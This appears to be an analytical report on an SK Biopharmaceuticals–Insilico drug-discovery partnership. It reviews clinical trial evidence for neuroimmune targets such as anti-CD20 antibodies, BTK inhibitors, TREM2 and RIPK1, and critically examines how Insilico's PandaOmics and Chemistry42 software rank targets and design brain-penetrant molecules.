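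In **amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS)**, the nerve cells that control the muscles die. When researchers removed the faulty gene from microglia and related immune cells in mice with a human ALS mutation, the disease began at about the usual time but progressed more slowly. This suggests that microglia speed up the disease but don't start it. Treatments based on this idea have not helped patients so far. The antibiotic minocycline makes microglia less active in mice, but in a trial of 412 people with ALS, those who took it deteriorated 25% faster than those on placebo.

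**Alzheimer's disease** has the best genetic evidence of the three. Several genes that affect a person's risk are active mainly in microglia. People are born with their variants of these genes, so the disease cannot have caused them, which makes it likely that microglia contribute to Alzheimer's. This evidence doesn't show whether a drug should make microglia more or less active, or at what age patients should take it.

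### Anti-CD20 antibodies

CD20, a protein on the surface of most B cells, is the clearest success among neuroimmune targets. Roche's antibody ocrelizumab (Ocrevus) attaches to CD20 and causes the body to destroy the cell.

In two identical Phase 3 trials, OPERA I and II, 1,656 people with relapsing MS took either ocrelizumab or an older treatment, interferon beta-1a, for 96 weeks. In both trials, people on ocrelizumab averaged 0.16 relapses a year, compared with 0.29 for those on interferon. Disability worsened and stayed worse for at least 12 weeks in 9.1% of people on ocrelizumab and 13.6% of those on interferon. Brain scans showed about 95% fewer areas of new inflammation with ocrelizumab than with interferon.

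The result changed the view of MS among researchers, who had long blamed T cells for most of the damage. The mature cells that make most antibodies do not carry CD20, so they survive the treatment, and patients improve well before their antibody levels fall much. B cells must therefore do much of their harm other than by making antibodies, probably by stimulating T cells.

Ocrelizumab helps less in primary progressive MS. In the ORATORIO trial of 732 people, disability worsened lastingly in 32.9% of those on the drug, compared with 39.3% on placebo. Ocrelizumab is still the only approved treatment for this form of the disease.

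### BTK inhibitors

Bruton's tyrosine kinase (BTK) is an enzyme that relays signals inside B cells and microglia. Anti-CD20 antibodies mostly stay in the blood, but a small-molecule BTK inhibitor can be designed to cross the blood–brain barrier. It might therefore prevent relapses and also treat the smouldering inflammation that the antibodies don't reach.

Evobrutinib, the first BTK inhibitor to finish Phase 3 trials in MS, was no better at preventing relapses than teriflunomide, an older pill, and disability progressed in 6.0% of patients on evobrutinib and 5.8% on teriflunomide, according to *Aggressive treatment of early acute focal inflammatory activity to extend the window*. One possible explanation is that too little of the drug reached the brain.

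Sanofi's tolebrutinib reaches the brain in larger amounts. In a Phase 2 trial of 126 people, the highest dose reduced new inflamed areas on brain scans by 85% compared with placebo after 12 weeks (*B cell targeted therapies in inflammatory autoimmune disease*). The larger trials were less successful. *Tolebrutinib versus Teriflunomide in Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* (Oh, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) reported the two GEMINI trials, and Sanofi (2025) announced that another trial, PERSEUS, had failed. A second brain-penetrating BTK inhibitor, Roche's fenebrutinib, did better. Roche published its results in primary progressive MS in February (Roche, 2026) and in relapsing MS in April (Roche, 2026).

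| Trial | Patients | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI 1 and 2 (tolebrutinib) | 1,873 with relapsing MS | Teriflunomide | No difference in relapses: 0.13 and 0.12 a year in one trial, 0.11 and 0.11 in the other |
| HERCULES (tolebrutinib) | 1,131 with secondary progressive MS and no recent relapses | Placebo | Lasting worsening of disability in 22.6%, against 30.7% |
| PERSEUS (tolebrutinib) | People with primary progressive MS | Placebo | No significant delay in worsening |
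| FENhance 1 and 2 (fenebrutinib) | 1,497 with relapsing MS | Teriflunomide | Relapse rates 51.1% and 58.5% lower |
| FENtrepid (fenebrutinib) | 985 with primary progressive MS | Ocrelizumab | At least about as good: risk of worsening 12% lower, but possibly no different |

HERCULES was the first trial in which a drug slowed disability in people with secondary progressive MS who no longer had relapses. For every 12 people who took tolebrutinib for about two and a half years, roughly one fewer had a lasting decline than on placebo. Walking slowed in fewer people on the drug, but about as many lost hand function as on placebo, and brains shrank at a similar rate in both groups.

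In the GEMINI trials, tolebrutinib may also have had an effect on disability, which worsened in 8.3% of people taking it and 11.3% of those taking teriflunomide. The trials' statistical plan did not allow a formal test of that difference because the drug had failed to reduce relapses.

It is also unclear whether tolebrutinib works by calming microglia, as its developers intended. *Beyond relapses* describes a study of long-lasting MS lesions with a rim of active immune cells, which researchers consider a sign of smouldering inflammation. Seven people switched from anti-CD20 drugs to tolebrutinib and six did not. After 96 weeks, neither the number nor the size of these lesions had changed significantly, although 13 people are too few to rule out an effect. In October 2026, Roche announced Phase 3 data in which fenebrutinib significantly affected such lesions (Europa Press, *Fenebrutinib (Roche)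 muestra un efecto significativo en las lesiones crónicas activas*, 2026). If confirmed, this would be better evidence that a BTK inhibitor can act on inflammation within the brain.

#### Two regulators and one drug

The FDA refused to approve tolebrutinib in December 2025. In its letter, the agency cited six cases of severe liver injury among about 2,700 patients, according to BioSpace's *Sanofi’s MS Drug Tripped Up by Toxicities, Unclear Benefit, Rejection Letter Reveals* (2026). One of the six needed a liver transplant and died.

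The FDA also doubted Sanofi's interpretation of HERCULES. Sanofi had not collected the older brain scans needed to separate patients with ongoing inflammatory activity from those without it. It later tried to obtain them, but could get them only from people who had stayed in a follow-up study, who might not be typical. The FDA's analysis of these data suggested that most of the benefit went to patients with active disease, who already have other treatments. If so, tolebrutinib may have done roughly what existing drugs do in HERCULES patients.

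The European Union authorised the drug on 19 June 2026, three days before SK and Insilico announced their agreement. The European Medicines Agency explains in *Cenrifki (tolebrutinib)* (2026) that patients had few alternatives and that doctors could manage the liver risk with regular blood tests. It reports higher rates of worsening than the published trial, 26.9% on the drug and 37.2% on placebo, but almost the same relative difference.

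*Tolebrutinib liver safety* (Giovannoni, 2026) is an October letter asking the FDA to reconsider. Giovannoni is a neurologist who helped run HERCULES and declares other conflicts of interest. He points out that all six severe cases began within the first 90 days, and proposes that pharmacies supply the drug one week at a time for 12 weeks, releasing each batch only after a satisfactory blood test. This seems a practical way to lower the risk, but it addresses only the safety objection, and Giovannoni concedes that liver damage can accelerate between weekly tests. In one patient, a liver enzyme rose from 1.6 to 13 times the normal limit in a week.

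Fenebrutinib has its own safety problem. In the FENhance trials, seven people on the drug died during the reporting period, compared with one on teriflunomide. In FENtrepid, 1.4% of patients on fenebrutinib died (about seven people), compared with 0.2% on ocrelizumab (about one). The combined total is roughly 14 deaths against two, in groups of similar size. If the drugs were equally safe, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The causes ranged from infections to accidents and suicide, so a single effect of the drug is harder to identify, and the FENtrepid investigators judged none of that trial's deaths to be related to treatment.

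The FDA has accepted Roche's application for a BTK inhibitor to treat both relapsing and primary progressive MS, a first for this class of drug (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA starts review of Roche’s multiple sclerosis pill*). It is giving the drug a priority review (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Genentech*), so a decision is likely in the first half of 2027.

### TREM2 and RIPK1

TREM2 is a receptor that helps microglia detect damage and gather around amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in Alzheimer's disease. Some rare variants that weaken TREM2 raise the risk of Alzheimer's by roughly two to four times, which suggested that making the receptor more active might treat the disease.

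The American company Alector developed an antibody, AL002, to do so. In INVOKE-2, the first trial to test whether such an antibody helps people with Alzheimer's, patients with early-stage disease received one of three doses or placebo every four weeks. Mayorga, Burgess and colleagues (2025) explain in *Baseline characteristics for INVOKE‐2* that everyone continued until the last person to join had completed 48 weeks, so some were treated for up to 96 weeks. *Microglia in Alzheimer’s disease* reports that among 381 participants, AL002 neither significantly slowed the disease on a standard scale of memory and daily functioning nor reduced amyloid on brain scans. Alector ended the follow-up study.

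AL002 reached its target and changed what microglia were doing, but patients did not benefit. According to *Next-generation TREM2-targeted therapies for Alzheimer's disease*, patients' spinal fluid contained less of the TREM2 that cells shed and more of a protein that active microglia release. *The potential and challenges of TREM2-targeted therapy in Alzheimer’s disease* reports that shed TREM2 rose, but *TREM2-directed therapy in Alzheimer’s disease* reports that it also fell in the Phase 1 trial, so a fall is more likely.

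Some researchers blame the timing. They think TREM2 helps microglia contain amyloid early in the disease, and that activating it later may add to inflammation. Marco Colonna and David Holtzman, who study TREM2, argued in a commentary that the trial showed a weakness in the treatment's design but did not rule out TREM2 as a target.

They may be right, but animal experiments had given little reason to be confident about the timing. *Alzheimer's disease and neuroinflammation* describes mice without TREM2 that had less amyloid than usual at first and more later on. When other researchers briefly lowered TREM2 in mice with advanced disease, the plaques shrank by half, almost the opposite result. Tests of a close relative of AL002 also conflicted. *Emerging Alzheimer's disease therapeutics* reports that one group found less amyloid and better memory in treated mice, while another found no change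 in amyloid and more spread of tau, a second protein that damages nerve cells in Alzheimer's. Timing could also be blamed for almost any failed trial unless someone tests the drug in people at an earlier stage.

The case for targeting RIPK1, an enzyme that acts downstream of TNF, was simpler. RIPK1 can make cells burst and die, and it can make microglia release more inflammatory signals. Blocking it protected nerve cells in several mouse models. Sanofi and the American company Denali developed oditrasertib, a pill that enters the brain and blocks RIPK1. Volunteers in Phase 1 had enough of the drug in their spinal fluid to suggest that it would reach its target. But in a Phase 2 trial of about 300 people with ALS, it did not slow the loss of physical function. Sanofi later stopped a second trial, in MS, after the drug failed to lower blood levels of neurofilament, a protein that damaged nerve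 fibres release. The most likely explanation is that RIPK1 matters less in these diseases than it does in the mice.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The most obvious difference is how well researchers understood the cause of each disease. Relapses in MS and neuromyelitis optica are immune attacks, so a drug that stops the attack prevents the damage. In Alzheimer's and ALS, immune activity is probably one of several contributors, so even a drug that controlled it perfectly might change the course of the disease only a little.

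The direction of treatment was also clearer for anti-CD20 antibodies, which remove a type of cell that adults can live without for years, though with more infections. Patients cannot spare their microglia in the same way, because these cells protect the brain as well as harming it. The developer has to decide which microglial activities to change, and that choice can be uncertain even with good genetic evidence, as it was with AL002.

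B cells are also easier to reach and monitor than microglia. Most of the B cells that anti-CD20 drugs destroy are in the blood, so the drugs work without much of them entering the brain, and a blood test shows within days whether the cells have gone. A drug for microglia has to cross the blood–brain barrier, and its developer can usually judge its effect only indirectly, from spinal fluid or scans.

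Trials in relapsing MS also produce results faster, because new inflamed areas appear on brain scans far more often than patients have relapses. In 2008 researchers needed only 104 people to show that rituximab, an older anti-CD20 antibody, reduced these areas by 91%. ALS and Alzheimer's have no measure that predicts a drug's benefit so well, so a company may have to pay for a trial of several hundred people before it learns much about whether its drug works.

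Even in MS, scan results don't always predict how well a drug will prevent relapses. Tolebrutinib sharply reduced new lesions in Phase 2 but was no better than an older pill at preventing relapses in Phase 3. The results differed partly because the Phase 2 trial compared tolebrutinib with placebo.

The BTK trials show why it is hard to rank targets without considering the individual drugs. Fenebrutinib roughly halved relapses compared with teriflunomide, while tolebrutinib and evobrutinib did not reduce them. These were separate trials, but the difference is large. The three drugs differ in how tightly and for how long they bind BTK, in dose, and in how much reaches the brain. A poor result with the first drug for a target does not necessarily rule out the target, so companies that design molecules well have a reason to return to it.

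### SK's three targets and the comparison with Lyrica

SK and Insilico have not said whether their targets are in B cells, microglia, nerve cells or somewhere else, or whether anyone has tested a drug against those targets in patients. They also have not said whether all the drugs will be pills. Zhavoronkov, in a statement quoted by Fierce Biotech, mentions both traditional small molecules and "advanced new modalities", which could include antibodies and many other treatments.

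Hwang hopes each target will serve several diseases, following the example of Lyrica, which grew into a product worth 8 trillion won, according to 헤럴드경제.

Pregabalin (Lyrica) attaches to part of a calcium channel at the endings of nerve cells. Less calcium then enters, and overactive nerve cells release less of the chemicals they use to signal one another. Seizures, nerve pain and anxiety all involve excessive signalling somewhere in the nervous system, so the same action can relieve all three without having to correct the underlying cause.

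Lyrica's history is also less orderly than Hwang's version. Chemists did set out to make a drug for seizures, but the FDA approved it for nerve pain in December 2004 and for epilepsy only in June 2005. European regulators approved it for generalised anxiety disorder in 2006, which the FDA has never done. Pfizer, which sold the drug, could move into pain quickly because gabapentin, an older drug with the same target, had already been shown to work for pain.

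Neuroimmune targets are less likely to behave so consistently. TNF blockers are among the most successful drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, but in a 1990s trial, people with MS who received the TNF blocker lenercept had more relapses than those on placebo. Tolebrutinib's result in secondary progressive MS did not hold even in primary progressive MS.

Some immune drugs have nevertheless expanded to several diseases, and they would be better models for SK than Lyrica. Doctors first used eculizumab for a rare blood disease. It later won approval for a kidney disease, for myasthenia gravis (which weakens the muscles) and for neuromyelitis optica, because complement causes much of the damage in all four. Satralizumab, which blocks the receptor for the cytokine interleukin-6, may expand in the same way. Roche already sells it for neuromyelitis optica, and in a Phase 3 trial it reduced the risk of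 relapse by 68% in MOGAD, a related disease in which antibodies attack a different protein in the nervous system (Roche, 2026).

These drugs moved between diseases that share a mechanism. Hwang's plan is plausible if SK's targets act in a group of similar diseases, such as those caused by antibodies, but much less plausible if SK hopes one drug will treat MS, Parkinson's and a rare disorder merely because all three involve inflammation.

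Expansion would also be slower than it was for Lyrica. Patients can report within weeks whether a drug has eased their pain, and many of Lyrica's pain trials lasted about three months or less. Half the patients in HERCULES were in the trial for more than two and a half years. SK's separate trials for each disease could take as long if they had to show that a drug slows disability.

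## How Pharma.AI ranks and validates targets

Insilico and SK Biopharmaceuticals have not said whether AI found the three proteins their partnership will target. In its notice to the Hong Kong exchange, Insilico credits Pharma.AI with target validation, generative chemistry and molecule optimisation, but does not mention target discovery. Herald Business reports that the companies will do joint research on "three selected targets", which suggests they had chosen the targets by the time they signed. Either company could have proposed them.

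Discovering a target means choosing one of roughly 20,000 protein-coding human genes whose protein might influence a disease. Validation comes afterwards, and *Exploring Artificial Intelligence's Potential to Enhance Conventional Anticancer Drug Development* also treats the two as separate tasks. Software is most useful for discovery. For validation, it can collect existing evidence, but new evidence has to come from experiments.

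PandaOmics, the part of Pharma.AI that ranks targets, could still have helped if SK brought its own targets. Since the release of Insilico Medicine's *PandaOmics Version 4.0* (2023), users have been able to start with a target and rank the diseases it might be relevant to. SK would need this kind of analysis to test Hwang's idea that each target could lead to treatments for several diseases.

### From patient samples to scores

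PandaOmics runs online, and Insilico Medicine offers it through licences and collaborations, according to *PandaOmics* (2024). The company says its database covers 1.3 million biological samples, 47 million publications, 5.5 million patents, 3.2 million research grants and almost a million clinical trial records.

An analysis usually starts with samples from patients and from people without the disease. The software works out which genes are more or less active in the patients, and can do the same for proteins and for chemical marks on DNA. It pools the results from several datasets and then gives every gene a series of scores, most of them from 0 to 1. They draw on different kinds of evidence:

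- **Gene activity.** A gene scores higher if its activity differs more between patients and healthy people.
- **Genetics.** One score reflects disease-linked variants in the gene itself. Another spreads the signal through a network of interacting genes, so a gene can score well because its neighbours carry such variants.
- **Pathways.** These scores estimate how far a gene influences the chains of reactions that are unusually active or inactive in patients.
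- **Laboratory cells.** The software compares patients' samples with cells in which researchers have made one gene overactive. If the two look alike, too much of that gene's product may contribute to the disease.
- **Publications and money.** These scores count mentions of a gene in papers, patents, grants and trials, add up its research funding, and measure how often other scientists cite the people who study it.
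- **Language models.** The newest scores come from language models that read the literature and assess the evidence for a target.

Two further scores use machine learning to predict unreported links between genes and diseases. Matrix factorization starts with a table with a row for each gene and a column for each disease. A cell contains a 1 if researchers know of a link. The software gives each gene and each disease a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying the lists reproduces the known links as closely as possible. The same multiplication gives a value for every empty cell. For example, a gene linked to several diseases that resemble Parkinson's will probably get a high value for Parkinson's too.

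The other, HeroWalk, takes random paths through a network of genes and diseases, moving from a gene to a disease and on to another gene. Genes that often appear on the same paths as a disease score highly for that disease.

Insilico added both scores in January 2022 and placed them in the "omics" group, which is for molecular data. But the company describes matrix factorization as starting from well-known associations between genes and diseases. A user who switches off the publication scores to look for something new may therefore still get a ranking that depends partly on what researchers already believed.

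### How the weights change the ranking

PandaOmics combines the scores into one ranking. By default it now uses five core scores at equal weight, a setting that Insilico Medicine's *Prioritization Scores* recommends for well-studied targets. In the version described in an earlier Insilico manual, *Therapeutic Target and Biomarker ID*, every score was on by default. Users can choose other scores, or set a weight between 0 and 1 for each.

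The choice can matter a great deal. This example uses invented genes and numbers and assumes that the software takes a simple weighted average of three scores.

| Invented gene | Gene activity | Genetics | Publications | Equal weights | Publications at 0 | Publications at 0, gene activity at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | **0.60** | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | **0.70** | 0.57 |
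| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.60 | **0.80** |

With equal weights, gene A ranks first because scientists have written so much about it. Without the publication score, it falls to last and B ranks first because its activity differs most in patients. If the user then reduces the weight of gene activity because they consider it unreliable, C ranks first because of its genetics, even though the evidence for each gene hasn't changed.

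There is no correct setting for the balance between novelty and confidence, as *High-confidence cancer patient stratification through multiomics investigation of DNA repair disorders*, a study that used PandaOmics, also notes. Because somebody has to choose the weights, "the AI chose this target" is an incomplete description.

Users then filter the list with a traffic-light system, described in Insilico Medicine's *Druggability Filters*. For novelty, a gene with fewer than 50 publications counts as little studied and one with more than 168 as extensively studied. The small-molecule filter rates a protein highest if it belongs to a family that drugs can usually act on and already has a known compound. Other filters cover antibodies, the tissues in which a gene is active, and whether the protein's three-dimensional structure is known.

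The safety filter is fairly crude. Any protein targeted by a small molecule already in clinical trials gets the best rating. Otherwise, genes that cells cannot live without get the worst. BTK would therefore pass, despite the severe liver injuries among people taking the BTK inhibitor tolebrutinib. The filters assess the protein, not the future drug, so a target in the brain can pass all of them even if chemists later struggle to get a compound across the blood–brain barrier.

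### The ALS study

The published test of PandaOmics closest to the SK research is a study of ALS, *Identification of Therapeutic Targets for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Using PandaOmics* (Pun, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Eleven of its 20 authors worked for Insilico.

The data came from two sources. Public datasets supplied 237 samples of brain and spinal cord tissue from people who had died with ALS, and 91 from people without it. Some people are counted more than once because some datasets include two brain regions, and the same controls probably appear in more than one comparison. The second source was Answer ALS, a large American research project that turns patients' blood cells into stem cells and then into motor neurons. It supplied neurons from 135 patients and 31 healthy people.

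The team grouped the data into six analyses and ranked the genes twice in each. For "high-confidence" targets, they used the molecular and publication scores, plus some of the funding and reputation scores. For "novel" targets, they used only the molecular scores and a stricter novelty filter. They took the top 50 genes from each of the 12 resulting lists. They then checked factors such as safety, trial status and whether a gene changed in the same direction across datasets, and ended up with 28 targets, 17 high-confidence and 11 novel.

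The researchers then tested the proposed targets in fruit flies. The flies carried 30 copies of a short stretch of DNA whose repetition causes the most common inherited form of ALS, and this made their eyes degenerate. The researchers reduced the activity of the fly versions of the targets and examined the eyes after 15 days. They could do this for 26 of the 28 targets.

| Effect on the flies' eyes | Number of targets |
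|---|---|
| Strong improvement | 9 |
| Moderate improvement | 9 |
| Mild improvement | 2 |
| No effect | 4 |
| Mild or moderate worsening | 2 |

Eighteen of 26, or 69%, is a high proportion, but it is hard to interpret because the main text gives no rate for genes picked at random. The researchers' earlier screens had found many genes that affect this type of eye damage, so the random rate may be well above zero. The PandaOmics list would look excellent if that rate were 10%, but the software would have added much less if it were 50%.

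The 26 tests were also not fully independent. Two of the potassium channel genes, KCNB2 and KCNS3, have the same fly counterpart, so a single fly result supports both. When a human gene had several fly counterparts, the team counted the one with the strongest effect.

Some of the results conflict on whether a drug should block or activate a target, which is a more serious problem for anyone designing one. Patients' neurons contained less of the protein PPP3CB than normal, and Pun and colleagues cite research in which activating it reduced nerve damage. In the flies, however, reducing it helped. Alector faced much the same difficulty with TREM2 in Alzheimer's disease.

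Pun and colleagues wrote that the experiment "confirmed the power of PandaOmics" to find targets with potential roles in ALS. This claim is too strong for one test in fly eyes without a random comparison, but the results give some reason to study several of these genes further. Pun and colleagues also call for work in human neurons or mammals.

#### What has happened to the targets since

Insilico planned to publish the targets on a website, ALS.AI, and collect comments from ALS specialists before choosing the best targets for further testing. A later paper, *Machine learning hypothesis-generation for patient stratification and target discovery in rare disease*, used a different machine-learning system, NetraAI, which also identified 11 of the 17 high-confidence targets.

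The agreement is encouraging, but both analyses were done by computer and may rely on much of the same evidence. The 11 include HSPD1 and PPIA, which made no difference in the flies.

Other methods agree less. *Identifying Therapeutic Targets for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Through Modeling of Multi-Omics Data* scored 217 ALS targets with two ranking methods. Researchers or companies had already tried to develop drugs against all 217, but only 10 scored highly in both. Some of the other 207 are no doubt poor targets, so a low score is not necessarily a mistake.

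### TargetPro and TargetBench

Insilico also tests its rankings against history, with a method it calls the "time machine". It trains a model only on data from before a certain year, then checks how highly the model ranks targets that entered clinical trials afterwards. The ALS paper gives the formula for the main measure, enrichment:

enrichment = log₂ [(targets in the top *k* ÷ *k*) ÷ (all targets ÷ all genes)]

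If 40 of 20,000 genes later become targets for a disease and four of them are in the model's top 50, then 8% of the top 50 are targets, compared with 0.2% of all genes. That is 40 times the rate expected by chance, or an enrichment of about 5.3 on a log2 scale. A second measure is the probability that a random list of 50 genes would contain at least as many targets.

In October 2025 Insilico announced a more elaborate system, TargetPro, and TargetBench, a set of tests for comparing it with other systems. TargetPro learns the weights from examples instead of leaving them to the user. Insilico Medicine (2025) trained it on targets that had reached clinical trials in 38 diseases, some of them neurological or immune, and gave it 22 kinds of evidence about each gene.

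TargetPro scored 71.6% at retrieving known clinical targets. General language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, scored between 15% and 40%, and Open Targets, a public database, scored just under 20%. The language models got worse when asked for longer lists. Insilico says TargetPro's performance was consistent across disease areas.

After the work appeared in *Scientific Reports*, Insilico Medicine (2026) described the 71.6% as "precision-at-top-K", the share of the first K genes on the list that are known targets. This differs from the share of all known targets that the system finds. If a disease has 100 known targets and 14 of the top 20 genes are among them, the precision is 70%, but the system has found only 14% of the targets.

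Insilico did not explain in either announcement how it kept the test targets out of the training data. Removing a target's name from the training examples is not enough, because once a protein is in clinical trials, scientists write more papers about it and companies file patents. PandaOmics counts those papers, patents and trials in its attention score, so a model can identify a target from the attention that followed its selection. Cutting off all the data at a given year, as the time machine is meant to do, largely avoids this.

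TargetPro may favour genes that are already well studied. Insilico analysed which evidence influenced the model most, and the top two in every disease group were matrix factorization, which starts from known links between genes and diseases, and the attention score, which counts mentions of a gene. Molecular data were particularly useful for cancer, which suggests that they contributed less to predictions in neurology.

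The comparison with language models is also a little unequal, because Insilico trained TargetPro for this task, while most of its competitors were general models answering a prompt. Those models are now old. By May 2026, Insilico's public benchmark site included newer ones, such as Gemini 3 and versions of GPT-5, according to BioBenchmarks' *ScienceAIBench* (2026). The gap reported in 2025 may have narrowed.

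### What a high score leaves open

Retrieving known targets is a sensible minimum test, but a target counts as "known" once a drug against it has reached human trials, and Insilico itself says that nearly 90% of drugs at that stage fail. TREM2 therefore counts as a correct answer for Alzheimer's disease and RIPK1 for ALS, although the drugs against them failed to help patients. In 2025 Insilico said that TargetPro learns what makes a target likely to progress to clinical testing. Its 2026 reference to targets with "a high likelihood of clinical success" is a much larger claim, and the 71.6% retrieval rate does not support it.

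The test also counts a new target as an error, so TargetPro's precision falls if it ranks a protein near the top that no company has yet taken into trials, even if that protein later turns out to be the best target on the list. If SK's targets are as new as Zhavoronkov's remarks about Korean partners suggest, TargetPro's score is a poor guide to them.

Insilico says it assesses new predictions separately. Of the novel targets that TargetPro proposed, 95.7% had a known protein structure and 86.5% counted as druggable, both higher than for the language models. Approved drugs for other diseases already existed for 46% of the novel targets. Researchers had published an average of more than 500 sets of laboratory tests on each target.

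These figures show that chemists could start work quickly, which has some value to a partner paying for results, but they do not show that the targets are right. They also suggest that "novel" often means new to a particular disease, since a protein with 500 sets of published tests is already well studied.

Target research has a well-known bias, in which scientists study the proteins they have tools for and then find more links to disease among those proteins. The title of a recent article on Alzheimer's targets, *Beyond the streetlight*, refers to the old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. PandaOmics users can counteract the bias with the novelty filter and the molecular scores, as the ALS team did. But the team still kept only genes with some supporting evidence in ALS or neurodegeneration, which well-studied genes are more likely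 to have.

#### Tissue from the end of the disease

Surgeons rarely remove brain tissue from living patients, so most samples come from people who have died, often after years of illness. Gene activity in such tissue may be a result of the damage rather than a cause of it, as with the post-mortem evidence on inflammasomes in Parkinson's disease.

The mix of cells also changes as nerve cells die and microglia multiply, so microglia make up a larger share of a piece of tissue. Genes that are active mainly in immune cells will then seem more active, even if no individual cell has changed. One of the ALS targets, PTPRC, is such a gene, and its activity was higher in most of the brain and spinal cord comparisons. *Target discovery and drug design in the era of artificial intelligence* describes the same weakness in bulk tissue measurements and recommends measuring single cells and combining several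 types of data.

The clearest signal in Pun and colleagues' tissue samples was increased activity of the innate immune system, mainly in inherited ALS. They acknowledge that this might reflect late disease or "a general phenomenon in the dying brain". They included laboratory-grown motor neurons partly for this reason, since these cells are only 32 days old and may show earlier changes.

That solution creates another difficulty for a neuroimmune programme, because the cultures are meant to contain only motor neurons, without the microglia, astrocytes and T cells that SK and Insilico would most want to observe. They also lack the effects of ageing, as the authors acknowledge. The cultures may be early enough, whereas the tissue comes too late, but only the tissue has the immune cells. Growing neurons and microglia together would be a better compromise, though it still would not reproduce decades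 of ageing in a human brain.

### What experiments and human genetics add

Researchers usually begin validation by checking that the protein is present in the relevant human cells. They then reduce or remove it and see whether a measure connected with the disease improves, such as nerve cell survival or the release of inflammatory signals. They should also raise the protein's activity, because a target is more convincing if this worsens the same measure.

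Researchers later repeat the test with a compound, because removing a protein and blocking it with a drug can have different effects. Many proteins do more than one job, and a drug may stop only one of them. Timing also matters, because the ALS flies had less of each target protein while the damage was developing, whereas people with ALS start treatment after symptoms appear. Flies have no T cells or B cells, so a neuroimmune target would need tests in mammals or in human immune cells.

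Human genetics can help separate the causes of a disease from its effects in people, which neither tissue samples nor animals can do. As with the Alzheimer's risk genes, the disease cannot have caused a variant that people were born with. Some variants also show whether a drug should increase or decrease a protein's activity. People born with a non-working copy of the gene PCSK9 have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks, and drugs that block the protein have the same effects.

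Genetics also has limits. Many variants lie between genes, and it can take years to work out which gene they affect. A variant that changes the risk of developing a disease may not affect how quickly the disease progresses, and patients with ALS or Parkinson's need a drug that slows progression. In ALS, mutations in the four best-known genes account for about 48% of inherited cases but only 5% of non-inherited cases, which make up about nine in ten.

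The strongest genetic evidence may also point to proteins that are hard to target with a pill. PandaOmics removed three of those four ALS genes, C9orf72, TARDBP and FUS, because they were not in its druggable classes. The team left out the fourth, SOD1, because its role was already well established. Tofersen, an approved ALS drug, reduces production of the SOD1 protein. It is a short strand of modified genetic material that doctors inject into the spinal fluid. A filter designed for small molecules can therefore exclude targets that other types of drug could reach.

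TNIK, the target of the lung drug rentosertib, is Insilico's best-known example of a target that went from a PandaOmics ranking to tests in patients. Once the companies name SK's three targets, genetic evidence will be the easiest kind for outsiders to check, because many large genetic studies are public.

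## How Pharma.AI designs molecules that can enter the brain

Once SK and Insilico have a target, they need a molecule that can reach it and act on it. Insilico designs small molecules with Chemistry42, software it launched in 2020 and also licenses to other drug companies. The fullest public description of the software is the paper *Chemistry42* (Ivanenkov, Polykovskiy and colleagues, 2023), whose nine authors all worked for Insilico.

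### From a protein to a shortlist

Users start with either the three-dimensional structure of the target protein or a molecule known to act on it. If they have the structure, the software finds pockets on the protein's surface where a small molecule could bind, and users choose one. If they have only a known molecule, the software looks for new ones with a similar shape. In both cases, users can require the new molecules to make certain contacts with the protein.

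Insilico used the first approach for rentosertib, its lung drug. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the team chose the pocket where the target, TNIK, normally binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. Each design had to form a hydrogen bond at one point in the pocket and place an oily group near another. The team also set acceptable ranges for eight properties, including the molecule's weight and number of rings.

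More than 40 generative models then propose structures in parallel. Some write a molecule as a string of characters, much as a language model writes a sentence. Others build it as a network of atoms and bonds, or arrange its atoms in three dimensions. Insilico started with a single model, but *From Paper to Industrial-scale Platform*, its history of the software, explains that one model could not yet produce new molecules with the right properties that chemists could also make.

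The software scores each proposed structure in several ways:

- **Warning signs.** More than 460 rules exclude structures with reactive, unstable or potentially toxic parts.
- **Fit to the target.** The software works out which shapes the molecule can take, places it in the pocket and estimates how tightly it will bind.
- **Novelty.** A molecule scores higher if it differs more from known ones.
- **Ease of synthesis.** The software breaks the molecule into pieces and checks whether they match any of about 200,000 common chemical building blocks.
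- **Absorption and toxicity.** Simple rules estimate whether the molecule would work as a pill, and another module looks for places where the body is likely to break it down. Users can add their own predictors.

Users decide how much weight each score gets and how strict it is. A simple formula with these features would be:

score = F × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each *s* is the result from one scoring module, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight the user gives it. *F* is 1 if the molecule passes all the compulsory filters and 0 otherwise. Insilico's own calculation may be more complicated. For example, it might multiply the scores instead of adding them, so that several good scores couldn't make up for a terrible one.

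For a brain drug, the weights can change which molecule ranks higher. Suppose one molecule scores 0.9 for fit and 0.3 for predicted brain entry, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8. If fit counts three times as much as brain entry, the first has the higher weighted average, 0.75 to 0.73. With equal weights, the second ranks higher, 0.75 to 0.60.

Outsiders can study this kind of calculation in the public code of REINVENT 4, a similar AstraZeneca program described in *Reinvent 4* (Loeffler, He and colleagues, 2024). Chemistry42's models are proprietary, although Insilico has released the code for GENTRL, the model it started with.

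After scoring, the software uses reinforcement learning to adjust the generative models so that they produce more structures like the best ones. The cycle repeats for 2 to 72 hours and also magnifies mistakes in the scoring. If the software overestimates how tightly a certain type of molecule binds, the models will produce more and more molecules of that type. Insilico trained the binding estimate on measurements from known pairs of proteins and molecules, so it is probably less reliable for a protein unlike those in the training data. This could be a problem for SK if its targets are very new.

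#### What people still do

Insilico's work on CDK20, a possible target in liver cancer, gives an idea of how many designs reach the laboratory. Nobody had published the protein's structure, so the team used one predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold software.

Chemistry42 designed 8,918 molecules. The team narrowed the list to 54 using a computer simulation of how the molecules fitted the pocket, followed by visual inspection. Chemists made seven, one of which was a weak hit. In a second run, the team kept the core of that molecule and had the software vary the rest. This produced six more compounds for synthesis. Two were successful, and the better one bound about 40 times as tightly as the original hit.

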